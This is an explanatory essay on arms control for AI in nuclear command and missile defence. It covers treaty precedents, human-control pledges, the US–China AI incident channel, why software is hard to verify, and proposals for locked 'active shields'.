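| Barriers between defensive software and launch systems | A software error sets off a nuclear launch | The systems' owner |

The ABM Treaty of 1972 shows how states can limit interceptors. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned interceptors in orbit and restricted large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later.

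Software that better distinguishes warheads from decoys lets the same interceptors destroy more warheads. Negotiators could account for this by assuming perfect software when they set a cap. A ground-based interceptor with a single kill vehicle can destroy at most one warhead in space, so 100 of them can stop no more than 100 warheads. A cap is harder to set for interceptors in orbit. One that hits a missile during boost destroys every warhead on board, but only a few interceptors are within reach at any moment, so their value depends on how many missiles the opponent launches at once. A complete ban on orbital interceptors, like the one in the ABM Treaty, would be simpler to write and to check. The United States could adopt either limit without an agreement, but Trump called for the opposite in his executive order, and rivals would know that a later president could lift the limit.

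Warning satellites have had some indirect legal protection. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could lead to nuclear war, but it doesn't forbid the interference. Later treaties barred each side from interfering with satellites that the other used to check compliance, but New START, the last of them, expired in February 2026. At the UN, Russia and the United States have each opposed widely supported resolutions on space. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records a 2024 vote of 167 to 4, with Russia against, for a resolution affirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. That resolution also suggested future limits on the use of force against objects in space. A year later, only the United States and Israel opposed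 a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, which 177 states supported.

The Pentagon's plan to link data from all its forces, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The plan may give commanders better information, but it also connects conventional software more closely to the systems that carry nuclear orders.

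Letting data travel in only one direction is a compromise between connecting the networks and separating them completely. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, describes proposals to isolate launch systems physically and to send intelligence to command centres through "data diodes". A data diode has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Because no reply can come back, an intruder would find it much harder to control a machine behind one, but could still send false data in. The last barrier would be a mechanical switch that needs two people. Missile defence software could then fire interceptors but would have no connection through which to order a nuclear launch. It could still mislead the people at the switch, so independent sensors matter even with a good barrier.

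Making nuclear forces slower to launch is more controversial. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for taking weapons off high alert, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. One way to slow a launch is to store warheads away from their missiles. But if two rivals did this and each needed a day to refit the warheads, the one that started six hours earlier in a crisis would have working missiles while the other had none. Both would therefore have a reason to start first. States with secure submarines can avoid this race by leaving the submarines armed and slowing only the missiles that an attack could destroy.

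A rival's sensors would provide the most independent check on a country's alarm, because they share no software with the country's own. In a false alarm, the rival's data could reassure the country's leaders, but only if they believed it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange warning data, but it never opened.

### Promises of human control

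The promises about human control are political statements, not treaties. In the most detailed one, a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy, told ChinaTalk that when he first suggested such a promise in 2021, Pentagon staff thought it was odd because they couldn't imagine anyone doing otherwise. He also warned against reading the promise as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, and said he expects AI to improve early warning.

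The word "informing" seems to extend the promise to warning data, but the sentence doesn't define which actions are critical. It is therefore unclear whether a human would count as in the loop if software removed a faint track before any officer saw it.

Congress has endorsed the same principle without making it enforceable. Its defence authorisation act of December 2024 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but sets no penalty for violations. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have banned federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

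In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House at the time, counts it as a success that both governments published the same sentence, but says he wouldn't call it an agreement. The sentence is also narrower than the American one, and China could use AI for warning and targeting without contradicting it. It also doesn't settle whether a leader who switches on a system like Perimeter during a crisis has already made the decision. Horowitz lists Britain, China, France and the United States, but not Russia, as states that have ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*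 (2026). It also offered to make its promise not to use nuclear weapons first a legal agreement with other states.

The UN General Assembly asked for more in December 2025, in a non-binding resolution that called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), and the other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that they objected to vague language that could restrict military development. The wording is broad, because it covers whole command systems, parts of which have relayed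 messages automatically for decades. But Britain, France and the United States had already made a similar promise about decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they could have proposed narrower wording.

American opposition to UN texts on military AI seems to have grown. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* shows that only North Korea and Russia voted against a general resolution on the subject in committee in 2024. In 2025, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in opposing a resolution to set up informal discussions in Geneva, but it passed by 167 to 5. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that opposition from large arms producers such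 as the United States and Russia left it unclear whether any future rules would be binding.

In the Rome declaration of July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts urged governments, with help from AI companies, to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. The declaration does not bind any government. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball describes the declaration and argues that human control is necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment and to hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

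Horowitz argues that the states most tempted by automatic launch, because they doubt their ability to retaliate, may also be the least willing to promise not to use it. If he is right, a limit on American interceptors might do more to win their agreement than better wording on human control.

### The US–China channel

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, the leaders of the United States and China agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

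The governments had not yet decided what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other. He adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. A channel designed for company accidents may be too slow for that. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

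After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how this would work. It is also unclear whether automatic interceptor fire or a cyber counter-attack would count as a major operation under Bessent's wording.

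Russia joined the other two governments in a joint declaration at the same gathering. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the three reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Its summary mentions no promise about AI.

Formal arms control was doing worse. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START had no successor and that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. The centre, which Horowitz directs at the University of Pennsylvania, still thinks governments may find more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear questions.

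### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some ships collided. The 1972 agreement required both sides to keep their ships clear of one another and to give warning of dangerous exercises. It banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's vessels, but did not limit the number of ships. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review complaints. Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, but only slightly.

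An agreement on autonomous systems would encourage militaries to share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy and to notify each other when something goes wrong. This could help because a software error may look exactly like a deliberate attack. Ships have this problem less often, since a captain whose steering fails can signal the fact and the other crew can see the ship turning in circles. Horowitz suggests building on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and accepts that outsiders would never be sure how autonomous a system was.

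An attacker could also abuse the agreement by disabling a rival's warning satellite on purpose and then reporting a software fault. To make that harder, the agreement could require states to report a fault within minutes and release the system's records soon afterwards, although a determined state could prepare false records in advance. Sharing too much beforehand is also risky. If a military announced that its satellites dodge anything within 50 kilometres, a rival would know how to make them waste fuel. The two sides might do better to agree on how close their spacecraft may come and keep their software's exact triggers secret.

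### Why software is hard to verify

Traditional arms control relies on physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that were hard to tell apart from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

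Software is also easy to change. The number of missile silos is unlikely to change within days, but a military can replace a program in minutes and restore the old one before the next inspection. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code that changes if the program is altered. By checking the fingerprint, they could confirm that the copy they inspected was unchanged, but not what the program did or whether another copy was running elsewhere. Each legitimate update would also need a new fingerprint.

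Inspectors would learn more from reading the code, but a rival that knew how American software picks out warheads could design decoys to fool it. Horowitz adds that sharing information might help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. This objection is stronger for targeting software than for early warning, where both sides benefit if a rival makes fewer mistakes. He suggests starting with the modern equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing such technology would improve safety without adding to a rival's power, though he admits that nobody yet knows what the AI version would be.

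Inspectors would have more success checking physical barriers. Suppose a state promises that a mechanical switch will separate software from the launch system at each of its 50 command posts, but secretly wires around the switch at five of them. Inspectors who examine ten posts at random have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one violation, provided that crews can't undo the wiring before they arrive. But no nuclear power is likely to welcome foreign inspectors into its command posts, and a single hidden post would defeat the inspections.

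### Active shields

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987. A strict version would stay locked until its sensors confirmed that an enemy had attacked, so its owner could not use it to strike first. Patell and Guest's main question is how a United States with a large lead in AI could persuade its rivals not to start a preventive war. They call active shields speculative and well outside current policy. Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers and not the government that owns the weapons.

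To trust such a shield, a rival would have to believe that the lock was real, that the owner couldn't remove it and that the owner wasn't building unlocked replacements. The locked weapons would also have to make up a large share of the owner's arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest.

The owner might also feed the shield's sensors a simulated attack, wait for the weapons to unlock and then strike first. An enemy would try to hide a real attack so that the shield stayed locked. Patell and Guest point out that such deception could also spoil the negotiations, since each side would argue for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

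If three independent sensors must all detect an attack before the shield unlocks, the owner has to fake three signals instead of one, but a rival can keep the shield locked by blinding any one sensor. Even without interference, if each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks, all three will detect the same attack only about 86 percent of the time. Letting the rival run one of the sensors would make it much harder for the owner to cheat, but the rival could switch that sensor off before attacking.

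In missile defence, the owner may not need to deceive the shield. Interceptors that fire only at incoming missiles already meet a simple definition of an active shield. If their owner strikes first with other weapons, the opponent's retaliation is a real attack, and the interceptors respond as designed. The lock would therefore leave the incentive to strike first unchanged. Removing that incentive would require a shield that could detect which side started the war, or a lock on the owner's offensive missiles as well.

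Patell and Guest see more promise in narrower constraints such as geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. The weapon then only has to determine where it is, not whether a war has begun. For space-based interceptors, the geofence could set a maximum altitude. A long-range missile usually climbs to about 1,200 kilometres, while the large warning satellites orbit at about 36,000. An interceptor that shut down above 2,000 kilometres could still intercept missiles but could not attack those satellites. Satellites in low orbit would remain exposed.

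A rival might suspect that the owner could remove a ceiling written in software, so a small battery would be a more convincing limit. An interceptor would need only a few minutes to hit a missile during boost but over an hour to reach the high warning satellites. If its battery lasted ten minutes after it left its carrier satellite, it would lose power long before it reached the warning satellites. Inspectors could test a sample of the batteries before launch without reading any code.
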